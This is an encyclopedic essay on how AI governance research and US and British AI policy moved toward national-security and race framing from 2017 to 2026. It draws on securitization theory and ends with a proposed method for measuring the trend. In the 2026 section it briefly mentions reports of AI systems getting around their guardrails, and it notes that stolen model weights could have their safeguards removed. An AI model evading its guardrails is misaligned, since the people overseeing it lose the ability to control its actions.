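# The securitization of AI governance research and the national-security framing of AI policy

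## What does it mean to securitize AI?

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, and therefore accept measures against it that normal politics would not allow. Scholars have used the term to study terrorism, migration, the environment and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

AI governance research, done at universities, think tanks, institutes and companies, covers the rules, institutions and policies that steer AI or could steer it. Between about 2017 and 2026, much of this research, and much AI policy in the United States and Britain, moved toward the language and institutions of national security. Competition with China became a common reason for acting on AI, and export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, came to cover advanced AI chips. Much of the argument used race framing,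 which describes AI development as a contest between states, usually the United States and China, that one side will win.

Critics argue that treating AI as a national-security issue blocked cooperation with China, sped up military use of AI and weakened regulation. Defenders reply that security institutions were where people worried about AI could change policy. The dispute is hard to settle because "securitization" is used for an alarming speech, a licensing rule and a researcher's choice of topic.

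### Security as a speech act

Securitization theory began at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, so its main developers, chiefly Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, are known as the Copenhagen School. In the 1980s and 1990s, many scholars wanted to extend the idea of security beyond armies and borders to poverty, human rights or the environment. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver objected that they had kept the two assumptions most in need of questioning: that security is an objective condition, and that more of it is always better.

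Wæver proposed looking at what people do when they say "security". Philosophers call an utterance a speech act when saying it performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver argued that saying "security" is a speech act too. In his view, a state representative who applies the word to a development claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

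The idea of securitization came out of Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East could treat almost any contact with the West as a security matter, which removed the usual limits on their response. Reformers therefore had to seek change without provoking that reaction. Wæver read the détente of the 1970s and 1980s as a long negotiation over when a regime might invoke security, and the revolutions of 1989 as the moment when invoking it stopped working, because the elites themselves no longer rallied to it. He summed up his preference as "less security, more politics!" Scholars who use the theory have tended to distrust the security label ever since, and when they write that a government has securitized AI, they are often criticizing it for doing so.

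Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full framework in *Security* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the book, describes their scale for classifying public issues. Some issues lie outside politics. Others are political, and governments deal with them through public argument and ordinary procedure. Securitized issues have moved beyond those procedures, on the ground that survival is at stake.

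A minister might tell parliament that a rival state's lead in AI would end the country's independence, and ask for the power to take over data centres without court approval. The minister is the securitizing actor. The referent object, meaning whatever the speaker says is in danger and has a claim to survive, is the independent state. The rival's lead is the existential threat, the power to take over data centres is the extraordinary measure, and parliament is the audience. Buzan and his co-authors also allowed the referent object to be an economy, a national identity or an animal species.

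### Moves, audiences and real threats

An issue is securitized only if the relevant audience accepts the claim that it threatens survival. If a minister makes that claim and parliament rejects it, the minister has made only a securitizing move. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives a current example from AI. American officials have described Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Whether that description is accepted depends on European companies, voters and policymakers, some of whom have invested in the technology and had no bad experience with it.

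Securitization theory is weakest on how to tell whether an audience has accepted the speaker's argument. The article *WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* traces the problem to the 1998 book, which called securitization a speech act but then described a two-stage process in which a speaker makes an argument and an audience finds it convincing. A speech act such as a promise binds the speaker as soon as it is made, whereas persuasion needs a listener. The book gave little guidance on how to recognise when an audience has been convinced.

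Later scholars have tried to fill the gap, and the review article *'Securitization' revisited* collects their attempts. One proposal treats a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees and nobody has settled how large a change should count. Mark Salter divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own standards of persuasion. Paul Roe separated moral support from formal support, using the 2003 invasion of Iraq as his example. Tony Blair never won over British public opinion, but he got Parliament's agreement, which was enough to go to war. Rita Floyd, in E-International Relations' *Interview*, distinguishes merely rhetorical securitization from full securitization. In the first, someone names a threat and an audience consents, mostly tacitly. The second also requires the speaker, or someone under the speaker's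 power, to behave differently as a result.

A frightening passage in a commission's report on AI or in a chief executive's testimony is evidence of a securitizing move. To show that the move worked, a critic needs to identify the audience that mattered and what it then agreed to. Roe's distinction is useful here because much AI policy needs the agreement of only a small audience. A handful of officials can issue a rule that most voters have never heard of, and polling would then be weak evidence of whether the move worked.

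Securitization theory also doesn't determine whether a threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking uses the standard comparison: road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments answered terrorism after September 2001 with mass surveillance and war while treating road deaths as a fact of life. This shows that political responses aren't proportional to the number of deaths, not that terrorists are harmless. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American texts about AI, likewise argues that calling an issue securitized means someone persuasively portrayed it as a threat to survival, whether or not it is one. So a person can believe both that Washington has securitized AI and that AI might kill a great many people. Assessing that risk is a job for engineers, biologists and intelligence analysts.

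### Security by routine, and the difference between threats and risks

The Copenhagen account of securitization is rather theatrical, with a speaker, a crisis and a vote. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objected that it considers only the speech of powerful people, the moment when they intervene, and the naming of threats. A group of scholars whom others call the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, instead studied police officers, border guards and intelligence staff, whom Bigo calls professionals of insecurity. They found that daily routine could also turn an issue into a security problem, without a dramatic speech. *‘Securitization’ revisited* recounts how these professionals grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, so that officials came to treat them all as security problems and lost sight of other ways to see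 them, such as in terms of social inequality. Thierry Balzacq found something similar in the databases through which European Union agencies exchange information. Tugba Basaran showed that states used ordinary laws to set up waiting zones inside airports, even though the zones look like an exceptional measure.

A Paris School reading of AI policy would focus less on speeches and more on licence forms, staff vetting and which office handles a case. This is useful because much of AI policy consists of such routines, though they are better evidence of who has authority than of what an audience believes. The approach is also less precise. If routine handling by a security agency is enough to count as securitization, almost anything the agency handles qualifies, including matters that no one has presented as a question of survival.

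*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) uses the case of climate change to draw another distinction, between threats and risks. In Corry's terms, a threat is a direct cause of harm and calls for defence, while a risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible and calls for long-term precaution. He called presenting an issue as a risk "riskification". For AI, "that government will use its models to cripple our power grid" describes a threat and calls for defence against a particular enemy. "Models are gaining skill at hacking faster than utilities are fixing their software" describes a risk. This framing does not require an enemy, and it leads toward testing, safety margins and a body that monitors the problem indefinitely.

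Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of talk in 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They sorted passages under thirty codes and counted the passages under each. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6% concerned militarization. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, 3.3% concerned regulation and 10.7% concerned militarization. Some of this large difference follows from the commission's job, which was to write about national security. Because the method counts wording, it can identify securitizing moves but not how audiences received them.

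Scholars also disagree about what counts as securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Biden order as "risk-based securitization" because it singles AI out for special care and names national security among the things to protect. Corry held that the politics of risk is not a kind of securitization. His usage seems better for judging the critics' charges. If precaution against AI risk counts as securitization, nearly every AI safety law does too, and the complaint that securitization weakened regulation no longer makes sense.

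### Getting out, and when to go in

Desecuritization means moving an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics. Wæver generally favoured doing this, or never securitizing the issue at all. He thought that when people treat any problem as a security issue, they tend to put the state in charge, think in terms of attack and defence, and focus on outsiders rather than on what their own side is contributing to the problem. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend a similar approach for AI, in which governments talk about risks instead of threats and gradually bring those risks into conventional policymaking.

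But the case for ordinary politics depends on how well ordinary politics can cope with the danger. Some critics of the Copenhagen School argue that certain dangers are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment. Floyd's "just securitization theory", modelled on the ethics of war, sets out when this is so. It permits securitization if there is a just cause (a real existential threat, and a referent object worth defending), the actor intends to deal with that threat rather than use it as a pretext, the harm done is proportionate, and the effort has a reasonable prospect of success. The measures must also be aimed at the threat. Her later work *When is securitization morally required* sets a stricter test, under which there can be a duty to securitize only if securitization is the last resort.

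A university thesis by Rataj points out that Floyd's conditions require deciding whether the existential threat is real, and that states are chronically unsure about each other's capabilities and intentions. The uncertainty is worse with AI, because informed people disagree about what the technology will do as well as about what rivals will do with it. Two readers could accept all of Floyd's conditions and still disagree about whether securitizing AI is justified. Her conditions on proportion and success are easier to apply, at least to a specific measure, because one can assess what a given chip rule cost and whether it achieved its aims without first settling how likely catastrophe is.

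### AI, AI policy and AI research

"They securitized AI" could refer to the technology, the policy or the people who study it, and the evidence differs in each case.

Securitizing AI as an object means getting an audience to accept AI, or some use of it, as a threat to survival. Showing that this has happened requires texts in which a person with standing makes the claim, along with signs that the audience accepts it, such as a vote, a budget, or other officials starting to treat the claim as a premise. Race framing differs in that it treats AI as the prize and a rival who gets it first as the threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, one of the 25 texts in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study, takes the "free world" as its referent object and China as the main danger. A text like that tends to support building AI faster, while a warning about pathogens designed with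 AI tends to support restraint. Both are securitizing moves that involve AI, but grouping them together would hide this difference in the policies they support.

Securitizing AI policy means giving AI rules a security purpose and handing decisions to defence and intelligence agencies, national-security staffs, export-control offices and the think tanks that serve them. The best evidence includes the statute behind a rule, the agency that enforces it, whether officials must publish their reasons, and whether a court can review them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that many proposals for governing AI need no securitization. The Biden order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and the drug and aviation industries have long had similar duties. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled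 every model above some level of capability would probably require securitization first. Militarization, by contrast, is growth in the military's use, funding or direction of a technology. It can happen without securitization, as when an army buys software to schedule truck repairs and nobody claims that the nation's survival depends on it.

Securitizing a research field means that its members come to choose their questions, and the things they want to protect, to suit security institutions. The Paris School offers a reason to expect this. Fields of security professionals often include academics, whose presence lends scientific authority to the field's view of the danger. Evidence would come from changes over time in funding, in moves between universities and government, and in the share of papers that treat a state, rather than workers, users or humanity, as the thing in need of protection.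 Counting papers by topic alone would mislead, because a paper about export controls may oppose them. If scholars began writing about chip controls after governments adopted them, the field was following policy, and critics would be wrong to blame the field for it.

The three can change independently. A government could have an export-control office administer its AI rules while most scholars kept writing about discrimination and copyright. It could also ignore a research field full of security specialists.

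### One theft, three framings

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set through expensive training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for that training, and can try to remove its safeguards. If a thief took the weights of a leading model, people could describe the event in at least three ways.

| | Commercial matter | Safety matter | National-security matter |
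|---|---|---|---|
| What is in danger | The developer's investment | Anyone whom a misused copy could hurt | The nation's lead over a rival, or its survival |
| Where the problem lies | A dishonest employee or competitor | Weak protection across the industry, whoever the thief is | A hostile state |
| Likely remedy | A lawsuit, tighter contracts, better locks at the company's own expense | Minimum security standards, inspections, a duty to report breaches | Counter-intelligence, staff vetting, secrecy, limits on foreign access |
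| Who is responsible | The company and the courts | A safety regulator | Intelligence agencies and export-control offices |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use almost the same example to argue that a measure motivated by rivalry can help everyone. If the US government made AI companies protect their model weights from China, the same protections would also keep the weights from terrorists and criminals. Their argument is fair when applied to security measures like these.

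Commercial, safety and national-security views of AI agree less once the question goes beyond protecting model weights from theft. Suppose a company wants to publish its own weights for anyone to download. From a commercial view, this is the company's business and nothing has been stolen. A safety regulator might consider publication worse than theft, since everyone gets a copy, regardless of safeguards. A security official would mostly want to know whether a rival country gains more than their own. Or suppose a developer has found a flaw in software that laboratories everywhere use to store weights. On safety grounds, it should warn Chinese laboratories too, because a theft in Beijing also puts a dangerous model in unknown hands. On national-security grounds, the warning looks like help to an adversary, and an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

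The national-security description of the theft becomes a securitizing move when someone argues that the loss endangers the nation's survival and that the government must therefore do what it normally could not, such as take control of the laboratory. It is not securitization if the police simply investigate the theft as espionage under existing criminal law. The commercial description belongs to ordinary politics and law, and the safety description is close to what Corry meant by riskification.

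### Extinction as a security claim

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are also securitizing moves. The best known is a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its referent object is humanity, so it attempts what Buzan and Wæver later called macrosecuritization, securitization on behalf of something larger than a state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based because it names extinction and compares AI to dangers that have led governments to take exceptional steps. That reading is open to argument, since the Center asked for priority without proposing emergency powers, and a good deal of pandemic policy is ordinary public health. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings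 of scientists, as risk-based. The participants also warn of existential danger to humanity, but they call for research and international rules rather than extraordinary measures.

Some people who object to race framing still securitize AI, because they want governments to treat it as an emergency on behalf of everyone. Widening the referent object from one nation to all of humanity changes who counts as an ally, since an extinction would kill China's population along with America's, but it does not guarantee milder measures. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited national rivalry when it proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2019 about technologies that could devastate civilisation, considered mass surveillance as a way to stop people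 from developing them.

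## How did AI governance turn toward national security?

In the mid-2010s, people who wrote about governing AI mostly described problems that all countries would share: biased automated decisions, accidents, criminal misuse and, in the long run, machines that escape human control. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought researchers to Asilomar in California, where they endorsed 23 principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Davutoğlu recalls in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that OpenAI and Anthropic also described their missions in universal terms, and that the early research community valued openness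 and work across borders.

These researchers thought about races and security, but they didn't argue that one country had to beat another. The Asilomar principles warned against an arms race in autonomous weapons. In February 2018 a group from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere published a report that sorted malicious uses of AI into threats to digital, physical and political security.

Some politicians were already arguing that leadership in AI mattered for national security. In autumn 2016, Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing by warning that losing that leadership to China, Russia or others could have "grave implications for national security", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Nothing in the public record suggests that he got the idea from AI governance researchers.

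### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. It aimed to make the country's AI theory, technology and applications world-leading by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The plan also promised AI laws and ethical norms, but Americans paid most attention to the 2030 goal. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that called the AI contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing that contest to the plan's publication. Cruz's hearing shows the fear is somewhat older, but the plan tied it to an official Chinese document and a deadline.

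American policy toward China was changing independently of AI. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the 2017 National Security Strategy was the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Congress then barred federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. So some of the apparent turn in AI policy was a turn in China policy that would probably have affected any advanced technology.

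Defence-minded think tanks helped to lead this change, and university researchers mostly followed. In March 2018 Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a study of the Chinese plan in which he scored China's overall AI capacity at about half of America's. His score was a reason for calm, but he was responding to alarm that others had already raised.

### The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

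In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and told it to recommend ways of developing AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs". The law therefore set the framing before the Commission began its work. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the Commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

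NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, has two parts, on defending America and on "winning the technology competition". It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics. It also recommended that the Pentagon raise its yearly spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025, and that the government raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion by 2026 (Marine Corps Times, 2021).

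The report also has chapters on civil liberties, on testing AI systems, and on working with allies and competitors to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons. The commissioners discussed reliability largely as a condition for using AI, saying that officials need "justified confidence" in a system before they field it. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* describes the report's overall message as a choice between adopting AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war.

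The Commission mattered because it turned a general worry into budgets and draft legislation. By the time it published its final report, the government had already adopted some of its interim recommendations in whole or in part, according to Marine Corps Times. Other members of Congress were using the same language. In 2020 a bipartisan House task force on the future of defence wrote that the United States must "undertake and win the artificial intelligence race", as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. AI was not yet the centre of China policy, though. House Republicans formed a China Task Force in the same year, and Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, notes that the technology section of its report dealt mainly with 5G networks and less with AI. In January 2023 the House went further and set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist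 Party.

Researchers helped lead this stage. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked at the NSCAI and later at the White House. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traced the October 2022 chip export controls to Matheny and others who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. This was probably the closest researchers came to leading policy. Matheny may have brought a concern about catastrophe into security institutions, or they may have hired him because he already shared their concerns. His career history can't show which, and drafts and minutes would be better evidence.

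### China at Bletchley, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months many leading AI scientists were warning publicly about the risk of human extinction from AI. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and invited China, over the objections of some in his own party. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to work together to address it.

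AI scientists had the best claim to have led here, at least on substance. Sunak took up their warnings, and one of them, Yoshua Bengio, was commissioned at the summit to chair an international scientific report. But the government chose the guests and the agenda.

Rivalry with China continued, and the United States tightened its chip controls on the country two weeks before the summit. Transformer describes how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people at most mental work, was close; that it would arrive suddenly; and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. AI safety researchers had discussed all three for years, usually as reasons for caution, but officials who also believed that China was racing could take them as reasons to hurry. In this sense, researchers'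 ideas contributed to both the Bletchley declaration and the race, even where the researchers opposed the race.

### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme, November 2024

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* covers subjects from unsafe consumer goods to Taiwan. The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating so that suppliers would fill its orders ahead of others.

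Earlier American bodies had wanted the United States to lead in AI generally. The Commission chose a specific goal, AGI, and proposed that the government fund an effort to reach it first. It had little evidence that China was pursuing the same goal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report, nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in connection with the recommendation. The report also makes two errors that a reader who knew the field would have caught, referring to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and describing the company OpenAI as a model.

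Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but turned to the question of who would own it, saying he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

Most AI governance researchers seem to have had no part in the recommendation. One possible exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* had made a similar argument five months earlier and was widely read in Washington. It is unclear from Kuiken's interview whether the commissioners drew on it. Their proposal is a good example of a securitizing move that has not been shown to have succeeded. In February 2025, Congress was mostly occupied with the budget, and the commissioners were still presenting their report around Washington.

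### Paris and the Action Plan, 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, a successor to the one at Bletchley, that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). China signed the closing declaration, but this time the United States and Britain refused. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

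In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier interprets Vance's speech as a pivot after which "AI security" replaced "AI safety" as the main reason to regulate. That may read too much into the speech. Vance warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, but he spent more of the speech on economic opportunity and the costs of regulation than on any threat to survival. He was arguing against safety researchers, who had no visible part in the change.

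In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes the plan's claim that the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" and its call to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers". The administration's goal differed from the one in the 2024 recommendation. *Winning the Race* said that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Several officials doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

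On that definition, selling to China could count as winning. Phenomenal World points out that the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China that same summer, over the protests of security experts and former officials from Trump's first term. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Officials were thus loosening restrictions on chip sales, the policy many security specialists cared about most, at the time when they were emphasizing the race most.

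The Action Plan is clear evidence of race framing and weaker evidence of securitization. It asks agencies to test leading models for dangers such as cyberattacks and new weapons. But on commercial AI it mainly calls for the government to do less, whereas a securitizing actor usually asks for exceptional powers. It is uncertain who shaped the text. The White House invited public comments, and Transformer documents close ties between Trump's AI appointees and technology investors. This is evidence of who had access to the appointees, but not of who wrote the plan or whether any researcher changed it.

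By January 2026, members of both parties had accepted the idea of an AI race but disagreed about what policies should follow from it. Roll Call found Republicans using the race to argue for more coal power and faster permits, and the Democrat Gregory Meeks using it to argue for stricter limits on chip sales. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, complained at a hearing that talk of a race had become "commonplace" and worried that members kept repeating it without a strategy.

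### Catastrophic risk returns, 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Axios reported in May that the White House, after more than a year of removing constraints on AI, was preparing to vet the most powerful models before release. Trump then cancelled one version of an executive order because he thought its requirements could hurt American competitiveness. On 2 June he signed a weaker version. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that it leaves companies free to withhold information about their newest models.

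The White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Klare explains that the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, and developers can volunteer them for government review before release. Concern about dangerous models had returned, but the government gave an intelligence agency a central role.

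Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* treats the episode as proof that safety advocates had been right to predict, despite their opponents' denials, that models would become dangerous enough to force the government to act. But a correct prediction doesn't show that their arguments caused the order. A working model was probably more persuasive than a decade of papers, and Klare also points to AI systems that got around their guardrails and to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Company researchers did lead in one sense, since they built Mythos and disclosed what it could do.

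Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, observed that Chinese researchers had also begun testing for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the Shanghai AI Lab's results similar to his own company's. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators instead thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing the AI race. The public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

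At that meeting the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions on China the same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the restrictions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement as separate from the competition and calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

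## How far has AI governance research securitized, and how can that be measured?

No published study appears to have measured how far AI governance research has securitized. Researchers have counted race language in news articles, mapped the vocabulary of official documents and sorted papers by subject. None has tracked how often scholars present AI as a threat to the nation, or whether they do so more than before. Both those who say the field has securitized and those who deny it are therefore relying on examples, such as a famous essay or one researcher's career.

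### Race talk in the news

CSET, the security and technology think tank at Georgetown University, published the first of two counts, *Mainframes*, in 2020. The paper covers more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019. It counts those with a "competition frame", meaning that they describe AI development as a race between two or more actors, such as governments or companies. The number of these articles grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan.

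The researchers also recorded the purpose of each use of the frame. Most uses explained the state of the world, while others urged a change in policy or criticized the frame. The last two purposes became more common over time, so a rising count of "arms race" would partly reflect people objecting to the phrase.

In the second, much larger count, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It counted uses of the competition frame and three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 uses, compared with 688 for a world without work, 670 for the gold rush and 480 for killer robots. Competition's share of AI articles again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off, and was 1.3% in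 2020. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four frames.

That last figure reflects journalism less than it seems to, because three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the AI articles, and companies announcing products have little reason to mention great powers. The counts imply about two uses of a frame per hundred AI articles at PR Newswire and about eight at *The New York Times*. The database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*.

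The search also missed many relevant articles. It mostly identified the competition frame by looking for words such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. When Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles, they found six (2.4%) that the search should have caught but missed. That is almost as large as the 2.6% of articles in which the search had found a frame. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 3,000 articles and caught only about half of those it was looking for. This matters little for the trend if the search missed the same proportion every year, but a change in the phrases journalists used could have created an apparent trend or hidden a real one.

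Neither count measures the securitization of news coverage, let alone of research. An article about two companies bidding for the same engineers would count as competition, and competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Both counts also end before the 2022 chip controls and the release of ChatGPT.

### Official texts and hearings

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. For each government, they drew a network linking terms that appeared within 15 words of each other, keeping mainly the pairs that did so more often than chance would predict. A term with many links is central to how that government writes about AI.

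In the American texts, "risk" had the most links, connecting to 39% of the other terms in the network, while "security" connected to 24%. "Safety" was linked with the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability". In the European texts, "safety" was most closely linked with "health", as in the regulation of medical devices. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely linked with "stability".

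The American vocabulary looks more like riskification than securitization under Corry's distinction between threats and risks. But Guo and Zhang assumed that all three governments had already securitized AI and asked what each had done next, so their results can't test that assumption. They treated the three years as one period, so their results can't show a trend, and they didn't report how many documents they used. Their selection also seems unusual, since the American texts contain "automated system" 209 times, "discrimination" 49 times and "security" only 25 times. A collection with more export rules and defence strategies would probably produce quite different counts.

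Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, word counts in translation can easily mislead. Safety and national security are also hard to separate in English. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 91 policies, nearly all American, from 0 to 100 on how close they were in meaning to each of five goals. The twenty policies they had picked as good examples of safety policy averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. They also ran three different classifiers on another 883 American documents, and the classifiers disagreed mainly about which documents belonged under safety and which under national security.

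Carvão and colleagues consider this overlap a real feature of AI policy, since protecting a system from hackers serves both goals, and they are probably right. But their scores show that a subject is present in a text, not whether the text promotes or restricts it. A similar tool applied to research could make a field look securitized when its members had only written more about hacking.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the nearest thing to a measurement of securitization in congressional hearings. It is a close reading of six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and some of their arguments cast alternative forms of regulation as anti-American. Leach looked for shared assumptions and did not count how often each framing appeared,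 so the study can't show how common such arguments were or whether they were spreading.

### Counts of research

Existing counts of research output sort papers by topic or institution, and a topic label doesn't show what a paper argues. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) classified the policy papers that think tanks, universities and advocacy groups published in 2019 and 2020, with international affairs and security among the three most common topics. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) continued the series.

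Other studies divide the field in ways that have little to do with national security. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classifies 14% of academic and 20% of corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 under safety and reliability. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts studies by country and by the kind of system they concern, such as predictive policing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps which safety and ethics researchers write papers together. A new study could use the same technique to show whether authors at security think tanks have moved toward the centre of the field.

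*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and noticed that earlier authors often wrote about the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb. More recent authors frequently treat AI as a strategically important technology with civilian and military uses, and compare it with later arrangements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

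This is some evidence that part of the field moved toward security thinking, but it doesn't show how large a part, because Hatz included only works that used the analogy. A nuclear comparison also isn't necessarily a securitizing move. Several of the 43 works borrow from nuclear power safety rules or accident liability law, and the scholars reviewed tended to reject "arms race" as a description of AI development as a whole.

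No one seems to have systematically tracked the field's funding over time, or how many of its members move between universities and government.

### How to measure the field

A small team could do the missing study with ordinary methods. It would first have to define the corpus without reference to security, to avoid selecting the papers it hopes to find. For example, it could include any paper since 2015 from a published list of journals, preprint servers, universities, think tanks and companies, if its main subject is the rules, institutions or policies that steer AI. The team would then draw a random sample for each year and type of institution. It should also decide in advance how to treat organisations founded during the period. Leaving them out would hide much of the change, and adding them without comment would make it look as though existing researchers had changed their minds.

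The codebook, which is the set of instructions for the people reading the papers, should keep three questions apart.

| | Question for the reader | Counts as yes | Counts as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Does the author discuss national security, the armed forces or rivalry between states? | A history of military drone software | Advice on protecting customers' passwords |
| Frame | Does the author personally present AI, or a rival's lead in AI, as a threat to the nation? | A warning that falling behind China would end American independence | A critique of that warning, or a warning about humanity as a whole |
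| Remedy | Does the author recommend powers for security institutions? | Licences for chip exports, or intelligence vetting of laboratory staff | Safety tests by a civilian regulator |

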